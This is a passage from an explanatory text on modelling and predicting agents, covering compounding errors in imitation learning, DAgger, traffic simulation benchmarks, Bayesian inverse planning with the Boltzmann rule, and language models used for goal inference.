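With ε_π = 0.01, ε_m = 0.005 and 50 steps, the bound is 0.75. It reaches 1 after 67 steps and is uninformative from then on, since the distance can't be larger than 1.

The true distance is often smaller. Suppose the agent and the world are both deterministic, and at every step the agent model assigns probability 0.99 to the right action and the world model assigns 0.995 to the right next state. A rollout then gets all 50 steps right with probability (0.99 × 0.995)⁵⁰, or about 0.47, so the distance is about 0.53. Because the errors are independent, some rollouts go wrong more than once, but each counts only once. The distance would reach 0.75 only if a different 1.5 per cent of all rollouts went wrong at each step.

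The figure of 0.53 applies to the full sequence, so it may be less serious than it sounds. The walker starts at the same junction every morning, whatever happened the day before. If these are the errors for each morning's turn and destination, the forecast for the fiftieth morning alone is off by at most 0.015, and the expected number of café mornings is off by at most 0.75 out of 50. Errors have a larger effect when each step starts where the last one ended.

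### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Once a simulated trajectory has left the true one, the cloned agent model may face situations that the record doesn't contain, a distribution shift that the model itself has caused. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that the resulting losses can grow with the square of the horizon.

Take a clone that acts in the real world, so that there is no world model to go wrong. It errs with probability ε per step in the states the agent visits, and each wrong step costs 1. In the worst case, the first mistake makes every later step wrong too. A first mistake at step t then costs H − t + 1, and the expected total is at most

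ε × (H + (H − 1) + … + 1) = εH(H + 1)/2.

For ε = 0.01 and H = 50, that is 12.75 wrong steps. Ross and Bagnell's bound is H²ε, or 25, because ε may be an average over steps. If all the errors fall on the first step, half of the trajectories go wrong there and stay wrong for all 50 steps.

Growth of this kind doesn't need an exotic example. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quote a formula from Kääriäinen for a model that predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. One process that fits the formula is copying a left-or-right label along a chain, with a 1 per cent chance of a slip each time:

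| Length of sequence | Expected mistakes, given the correct previous label | Expected mistakes, given its own previous label |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 9.4 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 28.7 |

Once the model gets a label wrong, it keeps copying the wrong label until its next error. A test that always supplies the correct history can't reveal this.

### Asking the agent what it would have done

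Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It trains a first clone on the expert's recordings, then lets the clone act. The expert says what they would have done in each state the clone reached. DAgger adds these answers to the data, trains a new clone on all the data, and repeats. In early rounds the expert may act in place of the clone part of the time, so that a bad clone doesn't fill the data with irrelevant states.

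The clone now learns from the states its own mistakes lead to. If it errs with probability ε in those states, and one mistake adds at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over afterwards, the extra cost is at most uHε. With u = 3, the extra cost in the 50-step example is at most 1.5, instead of 12.75 or 25. The size of the reduction depends on how easily the expert can recover from a mistake. Someone who takes a wrong turn on foot can correct it at the next corner, so u is small, but u can be as large as H for someone who boards the wrong express train and may lose the rest of the day.

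Like counterfactual teaching, DAgger needs an expert who can answer questions during training, so a passive observer usually can't use it. The observer can't ask the walker which way they would go from an alley they have never entered. The main exception is an agent that the observer can run at will, such as a program. People can answer hypothetical questions, but they may not do what they say they would.

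### When log-loss escapes the quadratic growth

The quadratic bound takes the error per step as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) asked how large the errors will be after training on a given number of recordings. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) summarise the result as showing that a longer horizon may do no harm when training with log-loss.

This is because, by the chain rule, the log-losses of the separate steps add up to the log-loss of the agent's whole sequence of choices, so a clone with a low total has to get whole trajectories right. Suppose the agent's policy is one of 1,000 deterministic candidates. A candidate that departs from the agent somewhere on a share p of trajectories matches all n recordings with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and a single departure rules it out by giving it an infinite log-loss. After 1,000 recordings, the observer can be 95 per cent sure that every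 remaining candidate matches the agent from start to finish on at least 99 per cent of trajectories, whatever their length.

If each wrong step adds 1 to the loss, the expected loss is then at most 0.01H, or 0.5 for 50 steps. If the total loss has a fixed limit, for example because a journey either succeeds or fails, the bound does not depend on the horizon.

The argument holds only if the agent's true policy is among the candidates and each candidate is one rule for all steps. If candidates could use a separate rule for every step, their number would grow exponentially with the horizon H, and the dependence on H would return. For agents that choose at random, the guaranteed distance shrinks only as the inverse square root of the number of recordings.

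Real clones can rarely represent a person's policy exactly. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies imitation in this case, using interactive methods that let the learner see the states its own actions lead to. Foster, Block and Misra's result concerns how fast errors shrink with data, not the effect a given error can have, so an observer who measures an error of 1 per cent per step still has no guarantee better than the quadratic one.

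### Steering angles and other continuous actions

The log-loss argument also fails for continuous actions. If a driver turns the wheel by exactly 10 degrees and a clone predicts exactly 10.1, the total variation distance between them is 1, the same as if the clone had predicted a turn into a wall. Both the size of the error and how the world responds to it matter here.

In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the error of any smooth, deterministic clone that learns from recordings alone can grow exponentially with the horizon. This can happen even in stable systems, where a disturbance dies away by itself. A deviation that grows by 10 per cent per step is 117 times as large after 50 steps.

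The proof uses two possible worlds, each with its own expert. The recordings don't contain enough information to tell which world is real, and the corrections that stabilise one world destabilise the other. Applying no control would be safe in both, but it wouldn't match the expert's recorded actions. In a simulation of such a case, applying no control eventually produced smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

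Simchowitz and colleagues built these examples as worst cases, and ordinary driving may be much easier. Some methods can also avoid the problem in stable systems, such as *action chunking*, in which the clone commits to several actions at a time without looking at the results in between. Diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually refining random noise, also did better in the simulation. Plain cloning is enough if the recordings spread widely around the usual path and the expert's corrections keep the system steady. But in unstable systems, no method that learns only from watching the expert can rule out exponential growth in errors.

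The proof also assumes that the clone does not know how the world responds to actions. Some procedures use that knowledge to avoid the exponential growth, although they may need too much computation to be practical. This is a good reason to learn the world model separately where other data are available.

### Simulating an agent or reading its plan

If the agent is a program, an observer may be able to eliminate the agent model's error by running the agent's own policy. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) compared this approach with looking inside the agent for a plan.

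The agents played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. MuZero and Thinker plan explicitly by trying out moves in a learned world model. DRC has no such model but behaves in some ways as if it plans. IMPALA neither plans explicitly nor behaves as if it does. The task was to predict an agent's next five actions, and a prediction counted as correct only if all five were right.

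A trained network given only the current state and action correctly predicted MuZero's sequence of future actions 40 per cent of the time. Its accuracy rose to 87 per cent when it also received the line of play that MuZero's search had explored most. If the errors were independent, accuracy per action would have risen from 83 to 97 per cent. For DRC and IMPALA, adding the agent's internal activity as an input improved predictions only moderately.

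For DRC and IMPALA, Chung and colleagues also ran each agent's policy for five steps in a learned world model and gave the simulated future to the predicting network. This worked even better than using the plans of MuZero and Thinker, but the comparison is between different agents because the researchers didn't simulate those two explicit planners.

They then made the world model worse in three ways:

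- They shrank its network. In one example, the smaller model let the agent push a box through a wall.
- They made a quarter of the agent's moves fail at random, while the world model could predict only one outcome for each move. Five moves in a row all succeed just 24 per cent of the time.
- They displayed the agent up to one step from its true position. The agent then disappeared from the simulated images.

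Accuracy on the next five actions generally fell less with plan-reading than with simulation. Chung and colleagues suggest that an agent in a badly simulated world encounters scenes unlike any in its training and behaves oddly. A planner may follow its plan even if the plan is based on poor predictions of the future.

Reading the agent's plan gave no consistent advantage in predicting whether the agent would step on a marked tile within five moves. This prediction requires the observer to know where the actions lead, so an accurate world model matters again. The tests with degraded models used one trained agent of each type, in one game, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere. When the agent is a person, observers can neither run a copy nor read the plan, so their predictions are again subject to errors in the agent model.

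### Driving from an imagined future

Driving is a harder test, because the state is a camera image and other people are part of the world. *Model-Based Imitation Learning for Urban Driving* (Hu, Corrado and colleagues, 2022) describes MILE, a system that learns a policy and a world model together. Its training data was 32 hours of driving in the simulator CARLA, demonstrated by another program that had access to the exact layout of the scene.

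MILE compresses each scene into a short list of numbers and runs its rollouts on these summaries. The policy proposes an action, the world model samples the next summary, and the process repeats. In two rollouts from the same moment, the car drove through a green light in one and stopped when the light turned red in the other.

In a new town with new weather, MILE had a driving score of 61.1, compared with 46.5 for the best earlier system and 88.4 for the demonstrator. MILE completed almost as much of its routes as the demonstrator did (97.4 against 97.6 per cent), but its score for avoiding infractions was much lower (63.0 against 90.5).

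Hu and colleagues also cut off the camera for parts of the drive, so that MILE had to act on its own predictions. Performance held up even when the model imagined as much as 30 per cent of the drive. This shows that the rollouts are good enough to bridge gaps, but the model could correct its errors each time the camera returned, which it can't do during a long forecast.

It is less clear how much the world model improved the driving. A version trained without matching predicted summaries to later observations scored 63.3, about the same as the full system. Its average reward, which also reflects speed and lane-keeping, was lower (6,084 against 7,621) but varied considerably between runs.

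### Simulating everyone on the road

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge tests rollouts of real traffic. Given a map and about one second of recorded movement, a model must produce 32 possible versions of the next eight seconds for up to 128 road users. The world model is almost trivial, since a chosen movement directly gives the next position. Nearly all the difficulty is in the agent models, with each road user forming part of every other's environment.

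The main score compares the 32 simulated futures with what happened. For features such as speed and distance to other vehicles, it measures how probable the recorded values were under the simulations. Collisions and leaving the road each count for a quarter of the total. Even a perfect simulator would score below 1, because drivers are partly unpredictable.

SMART, a widely used model, learns by behaviour cloning on recorded histories. *Closed-loop* training instead runs the model on its own outputs. In one such method, CAT-K, the model generates its K most likely movements at each step, and the training rollout follows the one that lands closest to the recorded path. That movement usually strays slightly from the path, so the model is trained to return to it from states that aren't in the recording.

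Instead of querying an expert as DAgger does, CAT-K assumes that a driver who strays will head back to the recorded path. This gives a passive observer some of DAgger's benefit. The assumption is reasonable for small drifts, but Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLFTSim* that an abrupt return may not be realistic in a dangerous situation. They give this as a reason not to reward closeness to the recording.

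Two newer systems add reinforcement learning, with the realism score itself as the reward. They are Ahmadi and colleagues' RLFTSim and SMART-R1, which Pei, Shi and Shen (2025) introduced in *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*. The two papers report these realism scores:

| Model | Pei and colleagues | Ahmadi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SMART, cloning only | 0.7814 | 0.7824 |
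| SMART with CAT-K | 0.7846 | 0.7856 |
| TrajTok | 0.7852 | 0.7861 |
| SMART-R1 | 0.7858 | Not listed |
| RLFTSim | 0.7844 (earlier version) | 0.7867 |

Scores are comparable only within a column, because Ahmadi and colleagues gave every model the maximum score for obeying traffic lights. Waymo's *Challenges* page announces no formal contest for 2026, but the leaderboards remain open.

CAT-K added 0.0032 in both columns, and the best systems with reinforcement learning gained about 0.0044 over cloning alone. CAT-K also reduced the average distance between the recorded paths and the closest simulated ones from 1.39 to 1.31 metres. These gains are small compared with what the quadratic bound would allow. One reason may be that the horizon is short. The models choose a movement every half second, so they make only 16 choices in eight seconds. TrajTok, which changes the set of movements the model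 can choose from, did about as well as the closed-loop methods. Ahmadi and colleagues also suspect that scores are levelling off partly because of flaws in the measure.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

A café owner or a traffic engineer often cares about totals, and some errors in predicting individuals cancel out in a total. Suppose 1,000 independent walkers all have the same probabilities as our walker. A guess that a particular walker will end up at the café will be wrong 37 per cent of the time, but the number who end up there will usually be within about 30 of the forecast of 630.

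An error that all the forecasts share doesn't cancel out. An agent model that gives left a probability of 0.75 instead of 0.70 predicts 675 visitors, which is 45 too many. With a million walkers, it predicts 45,000 too many, while the random variation is only about 1,000.

Errors in opposite directions may cancel at one step but not over several. In the town where half the walkers go left with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.5, a model that gives every walker a probability of 0.7 predicts the right number of left turns at any one junction. Over two junctions, it predicts that 49 per cent of walkers will go left twice, but the true figure is 53 per cent.

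Collisions are worse, because real drivers collide so rarely that errors in a simulation mostly add collisions rather than remove them. If one simulated car is 20 centimetres too far left and another 20 centimetres too far right, their average position is correct, but both may be more likely to hit something. Simulated drivers also react to each other, so one car that brakes for no reason can hold up everyone behind it.

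Waymo designed its realism score to tolerate some individual errors. The score pools a road user's simulated speeds over the full eight seconds, so a car that brakes at the wrong moment can still score well if its mix of speeds is right. When Ahmadi and colleagues trained on this score, realism on the validation data rose from 0.7804 to 0.7830, but the distance between the closest simulated paths and the recorded ones also rose slightly, from 1.30 to 1.32 metres. When they rewarded closeness to the recorded path instead, neither figure improved.

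The score also covers only some road users, favouring those with long enough records. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) therefore adds separate rates of collisions, off-road driving and traffic violations for all moving vehicles. The realism score is more reliable for planners estimating the average speed on a road than for those estimating how often cars will crash there.

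## Inferring goals from actions

To infer what the walker wants, an observer can work out how someone with each possible goal would act, then compare those predictions with what the walker did. Inverse planning does this in four steps:

1. List the goals the agent might have, and give each a prior probability p(g).
2. Plan for each goal in turn. The world model gives Q_g(s,a), the value of action a in state s for someone who has goal g and continues to pursue it afterwards.
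3. Apply a choice rule, which turns these values into p(a|s,g), the probability that someone with goal g takes action a.
4. Use Bayes' rule to compare the goals by how probable they make the recorded actions.

After step 3 the observer has a separate agent model for each goal. Step 4 combines them:

p(g | s₀, a₀, …, sₙ) ∝ p(g) × ∏ₜ p(aₜ|sₜ,g).

The transition probabilities T(s'|s,a) are part of the probability of the trajectory, but they don't appear in this formula because they are the same for every goal and cancel out. Once the observer has seen the walker turn left, the inference is the same whether the turn happened to end at the café or the square. The world model matters only in step 2, where it determines which turn is worth taking.

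### The Boltzmann rule

Most work on inverse planning uses the Boltzmann choice rule:

p(a|s,g) ∝ exp(β Q_g(s,a)).

The number β measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the agent gets closer to always taking the best one. Between these extremes, the odds of one action over another are exp(β × the difference in their values), so the agent makes large mistakes less often than small ones. If the clone in KL-regularised search gives every action the same probability, β is 1/λ.

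Suppose the walker wants to reach either the café or the library, with equal prior probability, and that the value of a turn is the chance that it leads to the goal. For someone who wants the café, left is worth 0.9 and right is worth 0. For someone who wants the library, left is worth 0 and right is worth 0.8. With β = 2, the café-seeker goes left with probability

exp(2 × 0.9) / (exp(2 × 0.9) + exp(0)) = 6.05/7.05 = 0.86.

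The library-seeker goes left with probability 1/(1 + exp(1.6)) = 0.17. If the walker turns left, the probability of the café is therefore 0.86/(0.86 + 0.17), or 0.84 before rounding the inputs. Other values of β give different answers from the same turn:

| β | Café-seeker goes left | Library-seeker goes left | Probability of the café after a left turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
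| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

An observer who thinks the walker is careless learns little about the walker's goal from one turn. β reflects both carelessness and whatever the observer has left out of the model, such as an errand or a patch of ice.

The inference also depends on which goals are listed. If the square is added as a third possible goal with the same prior, and left is worth 0.1 and right 0.2 to an agent seeking it, that agent chooses almost at random. At β = 2, the probability of the café after a left turn then falls from 0.84 to 0.58, and the probability of the square is 0.30. A goal missing from the list gets zero probability, however well it would explain the behaviour.

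If the observer didn't see the turn, they have to add up the probabilities of all the ways to reach the final state, and the transition probabilities no longer cancel. Suppose the observer sees the walker at the square, and the only possible goals are the café and the library. A walker who wants the café ends up at the square with probability 0.11, and one who wants the library with probability 0.18, so the probability that the walker wanted the café is 0.38. Seeing the walker at the square is weak evidence that they wanted the library, because right turns more often lead to the wrong place.

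### Explaining 70 left turns

At β = 2, a café-seeker would go left on about 86 mornings in 100 and a library-seeker on about 17. Neither matches the 70 in the record, but a mixture does. If a share x of the population wants the café, the share of left turns is

0.858x + 0.168(1 − x),

which equals 0.70 when x is 0.77. The observer can read this figure as the share of café-seekers in a town, or as the share of mornings on which one walker wants coffee.

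0.77 is also a better prior than 0.5. With it, a left turn raises the probability that the goal is the café to nearly 0.95, and a right turn lowers it only to 0.36.

No such mixture exists at β = 0.5, because even if everyone in the town wanted the café, they would go left only 61 per cent of the time. The record can therefore rule out some combinations of goals and β, but not all. For example, a single walker who always wants the café and has a β of 0.94 would also go left on 70 mornings in 100.

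### From maze robots to reward functions

*Graphical Models for Planning and Imitation in Uncertain Environments* (Verma and Rao, 2005) uses goal inference to let a program imitate a teacher who doesn't finish the demonstration. The program first practised on its own in a 7-by-7 maze with three possible goals. It picked a goal, planned a route and tried it. It learned a world model by counting what its actions led to on every move, and a policy for each goal, p(a|s,g), by counting only the actions it took in successful attempts.

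The program then received noisy reports of a teacher's position, which were right about 85 per cent of the time. The teacher took a detour and stopped short of the goal. The program inferred the most likely goal and went there without the detour.

In another test the teacher was out of sight for part of the journey, and the program had to keep moving while still unsure of the goal. It averaged the policies for the three goals, weighting each by the goal's current probability, just as an observer can average over the policies of different people. The result is an ordinary agent model. For example, if a walker has gone left once and keeps the same goal, with equal priors and β = 2, the probability that the next turn is also left is 0.84 × 0.86 + 0.16 × 0.17, or 0.75. Verma and Rao showed individual journeys and didn't measure accuracy over many journeys. They also assumed that the teacher would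 act as the program would, and suggested learning a separate policy for each teacher.

A short list of possible destinations is enough for a maze, but many agents trade off several things, as a driver might with time, tolls and hills. Inverse reinforcement learning handles such cases by inferring a reward function. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas, Bagnell and Dey describe each route by a list of features f, such as its length and number of hills, take its reward to be a weighted sum θ·f, and infer the weights θ.

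They require the model's routes to have the same average features as the recorded ones. Countless probability distributions meet this condition, so they choose the one with the highest entropy, which is the one that assumes least beyond the recorded averages. When each action has a single certain result, that distribution is

p(route) ∝ exp(θ·f(route)).

This is the Boltzmann rule applied to whole routes, with β absorbed into the weights. The observer fits the weights by comparing the recorded routes with the model's routes. If the recorded routes have fewer hills on average, the observer lowers the weight on hills, and keeps adjusting the weights until the averages match.

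The Boltzmann rule can predict different behaviour when it is applied to whole routes than when it is applied to single actions. Suppose three equally good routes lead from the junction to the station. One starts with a left turn, and the other two start with a right turn and separate later. A walker who applies the rule at each corner goes left half the time, because the two turns are equally good, while a walker who applies it to whole routes goes left a third of the time. An observer who assumes corner-by-corner choice when people choose among routes would see fewer left turns than expected, and would wrongly conclude that people dislike the street on the left.

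When actions have uncertain results, maximising entropy over whole trajectories can make an early action depend on chance events that happen later. The causal version published by Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey in 2010 prevents this. Applied to the junction with arrival at the café as the only feature, it gives the café a reward of 0.94, because 0.9 × 0.94 is the logarithm of 70/30. The method fits one reward function to all 100 mornings, so the result is again the unreliable café-seeker. It includes a mixture of people with different goals only if the observer builds one in.

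### Do people infer goals this way?

Inverse planning may also describe how people understand each other. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed this in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005) and gave a qualitative account of several kinds of judgement. They tested it in detail in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009).

Participants watched a dot move through a simple maze and learned that it was an intelligent alien heading for a goal. In the model, each step carried a penalty equal to its length until the alien reached its goal, and the alien followed the Boltzmann rule. The researchers compared three versions of inverse planning, which differed only in their priors over goals, with a rule of thumb based only on the last move.

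In the first experiment, 16 people saw 99 partial paths and rated how likely the alien was to be heading for each of three marked places. In the second, another 16 saw a longer path and judged what the goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four complete journeys, then judged which of two routes the same alien would take from a new starting point. The figures are correlations with people's average judgements, and 1 would be a perfect match:

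| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal may change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal may include a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In some cases, the wall had a gap in it. If the alien walked around the wall, people thought it less likely to be heading for a place it could have reached sooner through the gap. When the wall was solid, the same path didn't make that place seem less likely. To make this judgement, the observer has to consider a route the alien didn't take, which requires planning.

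The last-move rule did nearly as well as the best model in the first experiment, because on most paths the alien's latest direction is a good clue to its goal. Their predictions differ when the latest moves fit two goals equally well but the earlier ones favour one of them. In those cases, people rated the favoured goal almost twice as likely as the other, as the planning models predicted, while the last-move rule gave both goals about the same rating.

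No single prior matched people's judgements best in all three experiments. Baker and colleagues also fitted β separately each time, and the best values for the top models were 2, 0.5 and 5. The lowest came from the second experiment, where the instructions had mentioned that scientists weren't sure how the aliens chose their way. The correlations are therefore strong evidence that people's judgements in mazes resemble inverse planning with some suitable prior and some suitable β, but an observer can't assume the same settings will suit a new task. The experiments also measured agreement with people rather than accuracy, because the researchers drew the paths themselves and there was no real goal for participants to get right or wrong.

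### Agents that plan partway and fail

The Boltzmann rule treats errors as separate slips at each step, made by an agent that knows the value of every action. But many real errors come from not thinking far enough ahead. Someone who walks down a dead end may take ten wrong steps for one reason. If each wrong step has a probability of 0.14, as for the café-seeker at β = 2, the Boltzmann rule gives all ten a probability of about 3 in a billion, and the observer will conclude that the person wanted something at the end of the street. Yet the same walk would be fairly common if one person in ten overlooks that the street is closed.

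In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) place the randomness in the agent's planning. Their simulated agent examines a limited number of possible future states, and the limit varies at random. It heads for the most promising state it has found, and plans again when it gets there or when something unexpected happens. The search is also slightly random, though it usually continues from the states that look closest to the goal.

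There are far too many plans the agent might have made for an observer to average over them all, so the algorithm Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS) keeps a small set of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. When the agent moves, SIPS shifts weight toward the guesses that predicted the move. It extends a plan only when the agent reaches the end of it, so it never has to solve the whole problem for every goal in advance.

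One test is a maze in which each key opens a single door and then disappears. An agent that wants the blue gem needs two more keys to reach it. It uses its only key on the first door and can no longer reach the gem. A method that assumes agents can always reach their goals would then rule out the blue gem. SIPS infers that the agent wants the blue gem, because a planner that looked only a short way ahead would have opened that door.

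In another maze, the agent went back for a key it had missed. A standard Boltzmann observer still favoured the wrong gem after the agent turned around, because under the Boltzmann rule a step back could easily be a mistake. Over ten journeys, the correlation with the judgements of eight people was 0.89 for SIPS and 0.51 for the Boltzmann observer.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also measured how often each method ranked the true goal first, after a quarter and after three quarters of the journey. The Boltzmann observer had to estimate values for huge numbers of states, so they added a version with foresight, which knew in advance which states the agents would visit:

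| Task | Possible goals | SIPS | Boltzmann observer | Boltzmann observer with foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi | 3 | 53%, then 67% | 33%, then 92% | 42%, then 86% |
| Keys and gems | 3 | 74%, then 74% | 33%, then 33% | 44%, then 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 78%, then 91% | 42%, then 56% | 73%, then 96% |
| Attacking computer servers | 20 | 65%, then 87% | 5%, then 5% | 94%, then 100% |

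Without foresight, the Boltzmann observer did no better than guessing on two of the tasks, because its value estimates hadn't settled after 250,000 updates. It also took 154 seconds per step in the maze, against 0.86 for SIPS. With foresight, it overtook SIPS by the late stage of every task. The table is therefore good evidence that planning as one goes saves a great deal of computation, but weaker evidence that SIPS accounts for mistakes better. SIPS also had an advantage because the imperfect journeys came from the same kind of planner it assumes.

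Journeys by real people are a fairer test of that account. With five participants, SIPS ranked the true goal first late in the journey 79 per cent of the time for the gems and 73 per cent for the blocks, compared with 33 and 20 per cent for guessing. These results are encouraging, but the sample is very small.

### Language models in place of the planner

Even SIPS needs exact rules for what each action does. In a kitchen, writing down such rules and planning for every possible goal soon becomes impractical. But Bayes' rule needs only p(a|s,g), which doesn't have to come from a planner. A language model can supply it directly by estimating, for example, how likely someone who wants a cupcake is to open the microwave next.

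*MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 134 videos of simulated people looking for things around the home. It has 600 questions, half about goals and half about beliefs, each with two possible answers. A typical question asks whether Emily, who has walked past a wine glass without picking it up, is more likely to be looking for a cupcake or a wine glass.

Their method, BIP-ALM, converts the video and a written description into a list of facts and actions. It then multiplies the prior odds of the two answers by the ratio

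p(action | state, first goal) / p(action | state, second goal)

for every action in turn, with further terms for what the person believes. The probabilities come from a small language model, which the researchers fine-tuned on 1,000 other simulated videos with known goals and beliefs.

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) is one of two later methods that use larger models. It uses a general model, GPT-4o, without fine-tuning, to suggest possible goals and beliefs and to estimate every probability in the calculation. If the answer remains uncertain, the program adds another variable, such as a belief, or includes an earlier moment of the story. It keeps a new variable only if the gain in certainty outweighs a small penalty for complexity.

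Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, wanted the general knowledge of a very large model without the expense of fine-tuning it. They fine-tune a small model and use the change in its probabilities to correct the large one:

p(a) ∝ p_large(a) × p_small,tuned(a) / p_small,untuned(a).

For example, suppose the large model gives "walk to the cabinet" a probability of 0.3, and tuning raises the small model's probability for it from 0.2 to 0.6. The action's weight becomes 0.3 × 0.6/0.2 = 0.9. If there is only one alternative, its weight becomes 0.7 × 0.4/0.8 = 0.35. The weights add up to 1.25, so the corrected probability of walking to the cabinet is 0.9/1.25 = 0.72.

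These are the results on MMToM-QA, where guessing would score 50 per cent:

| Who or what answers | Information | Goal questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Video and text | 88.5% | 93.0% |
| Corrected large model (Llama 3.1 405B) | Video and text | 76.9% | 81.3% |
| BIP-ALM | Video and text | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| AutoToM | Video and text | Not listed | 75.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro alone | Video and text | Not listed | 50.8% |
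| GPT-4o alone | Video and text | Not listed | 44.0% |
| GPT-4V alone | Video and text | 34.7% | 44.0% |
| People | Text | 74.0% | 82.5% |
| Corrected large model | Text | 72.9% | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | Text | 51.4% | 61.5% |
| o3-mini alone | Text | 46.8% | 55.6% |

AutoToM provides the cleanest comparison, because it uses GPT-4o and gives it the same information that GPT-4o received when tested alone. Inverse planning raised the score from 44.0 to 75.5 per cent with no extra training. Over five sets of questions about mental states, it raised the score from 63.4 to 80.9 per cent.

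The plain models did worst when a person opened a container, looked inside and closed it again without taking anything. GPT-4V answered only 4 per cent of these questions correctly, apparently because it inferred that the person wanted something in the container. Inverse planning should favour the opposite conclusion, since someone who wanted the apple in the fridge would be unlikely to close the door without taking it. But the result depends on how accurate the probabilities used in the calculation are. With Llama 3.1 405B as the policy and no correction from a tuned model, inverse planning answered only 21 per cent of these questions correctly. The correction raised that to about 76 per cent.

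DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which reason at length before they answer, did better than the older models but worse than inverse planning. The final version of *AutoToM* also outperformed large reasoning models across its five tests. The language models' scores date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. The scores show that the structure of inverse planning helped the models of that time, but not whether, or how far, current models fall short without it.

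### What a learned policy can replace

The language models above are a form of *goal-conditioned imitation*, which learns p(a|s,g) from behaviour whose goals are known. In the simplest case, an observer could ask walkers at the junction where they are going and count which way they turn. Suppose 86 of 100 people heading for the café turn left, as do 17 of 100 heading for the library. If the next walker turns left, the café has a probability of 86/103, or 0.83, given equal priors. The Boltzmann rule at β = 2 gives almost the same answer, but here the observer needed neither a map nor a value for β. The counts would also reflect any habits and mistakes typical of café-goers, which a planner would miss.

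The difficulty is finding out the goals. Labelling each journey with the place where it ended does not solve this. In the walker's record, all 63 journeys to the café began with a left turn, so the policy labelled "café" always goes left. With the recorded shares of the destinations as the prior, Bayes' rule gives the café a probability of 0.9 after a left turn. This is the same as the world model's probability that a left turn ends at the café, so the observer has predicted where the walker will end up without learning anything about where the walker wanted to go.

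Goal-conditioned imitation also depends on having seen similar goals and situations before, whereas a planner can generate the probability of actions under a goal that nobody in the record has pursued. Baker and colleagues contrasted planning with earlier methods that estimated these probabilities from large sets of observations. Suppose a bakery opens on the footpath that nobody in the record took. With an up-to-date map, the observer can work out that people who want bread will go straight on, and can recognise the first one who does. A policy cloned from the old record has no examples of people going to the bakery.

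This limit affects language models less, because their training text describes people pursuing a vast range of goals. When Zhang and colleagues moved their household stories to settings such as a medieval castle and outer space, the corrected large model still scored about 80 per cent. However, the stories still involved much the same kind of search, so they tested the model on new vocabulary more than on new planning problems.

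In the same household simulator, the smaller models planned less accurately as the number of steps grew, and only the largest model stayed accurate. Jin and colleagues likewise trace some of BIP-ALM's errors to poor planning by its language model, and others to missing spatial detail, such as which way a person is facing. The keys-and-gems problem combines these difficulties. To recognise that someone wants a gem that is now out of reach, an observer has to know that reaching it takes two keys, and how a person might have failed to notice this. A learned policy can make that inference only if its training included similar failures labelled with the right goal, whereas SIPS can work it out from the rules of the maze.

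## Agents that are wrong about the world

To infer whether the walker wanted the café or the library, the observer valued each turn using their own map, which is right only if the walker has the same map. Suppose road works close the left-hand street, so everyone who goes left now ends up at the square. The observer has read a notice about the closure, but the walker hasn't. The observer should then predict which way the walker turns using the walker's subjective world model, in which left still leads to the café with probability 0.9, and use their own world model to predict where the turn ends.

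At β = 2 under the Boltzmann rule, a walker who wants the café and hasn't heard about the road works still goes left with probability 0.86. The forecast depends on which model the observer uses at each stage:

| Model used for the choice | Model used for the result | Café | Library | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker's | Observer's | 0 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Observer's | Observer's | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
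| Walker's | Walker's | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Only the first row is correct. In the second, the observer wrongly assumes the walker knows about the closure. Neither turn would then lead to the café, so the observer predicts that the walker is equally likely to take either one.

The same mistake also distorts inferences about goals. If café-seekers knew about the closure, they would go left with probability 0.5, while library-seekers would still do so with probability 0.17. With equal priors, the probability that a walker who turns left is heading for the café would be 0.5/(0.5 + 0.17), or 0.75. The correct figure is still 0.84, because the road works haven't changed what the walker believes.

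The error can also lead an observer to infer a desire that the walker doesn't have. Suppose there is a third kind of walker, who likes the sunny left-hand street for its own sake and is as keen to go left as a café-seeker who doesn't know about the closure. With equal priors, the café and the sun should be equally likely goals after a left turn, at 0.46 each. An observer who assumes that everyone knows about the closure assigns 0.56 to the sun and only 0.33 to the café.

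### Inferring goals and beliefs together

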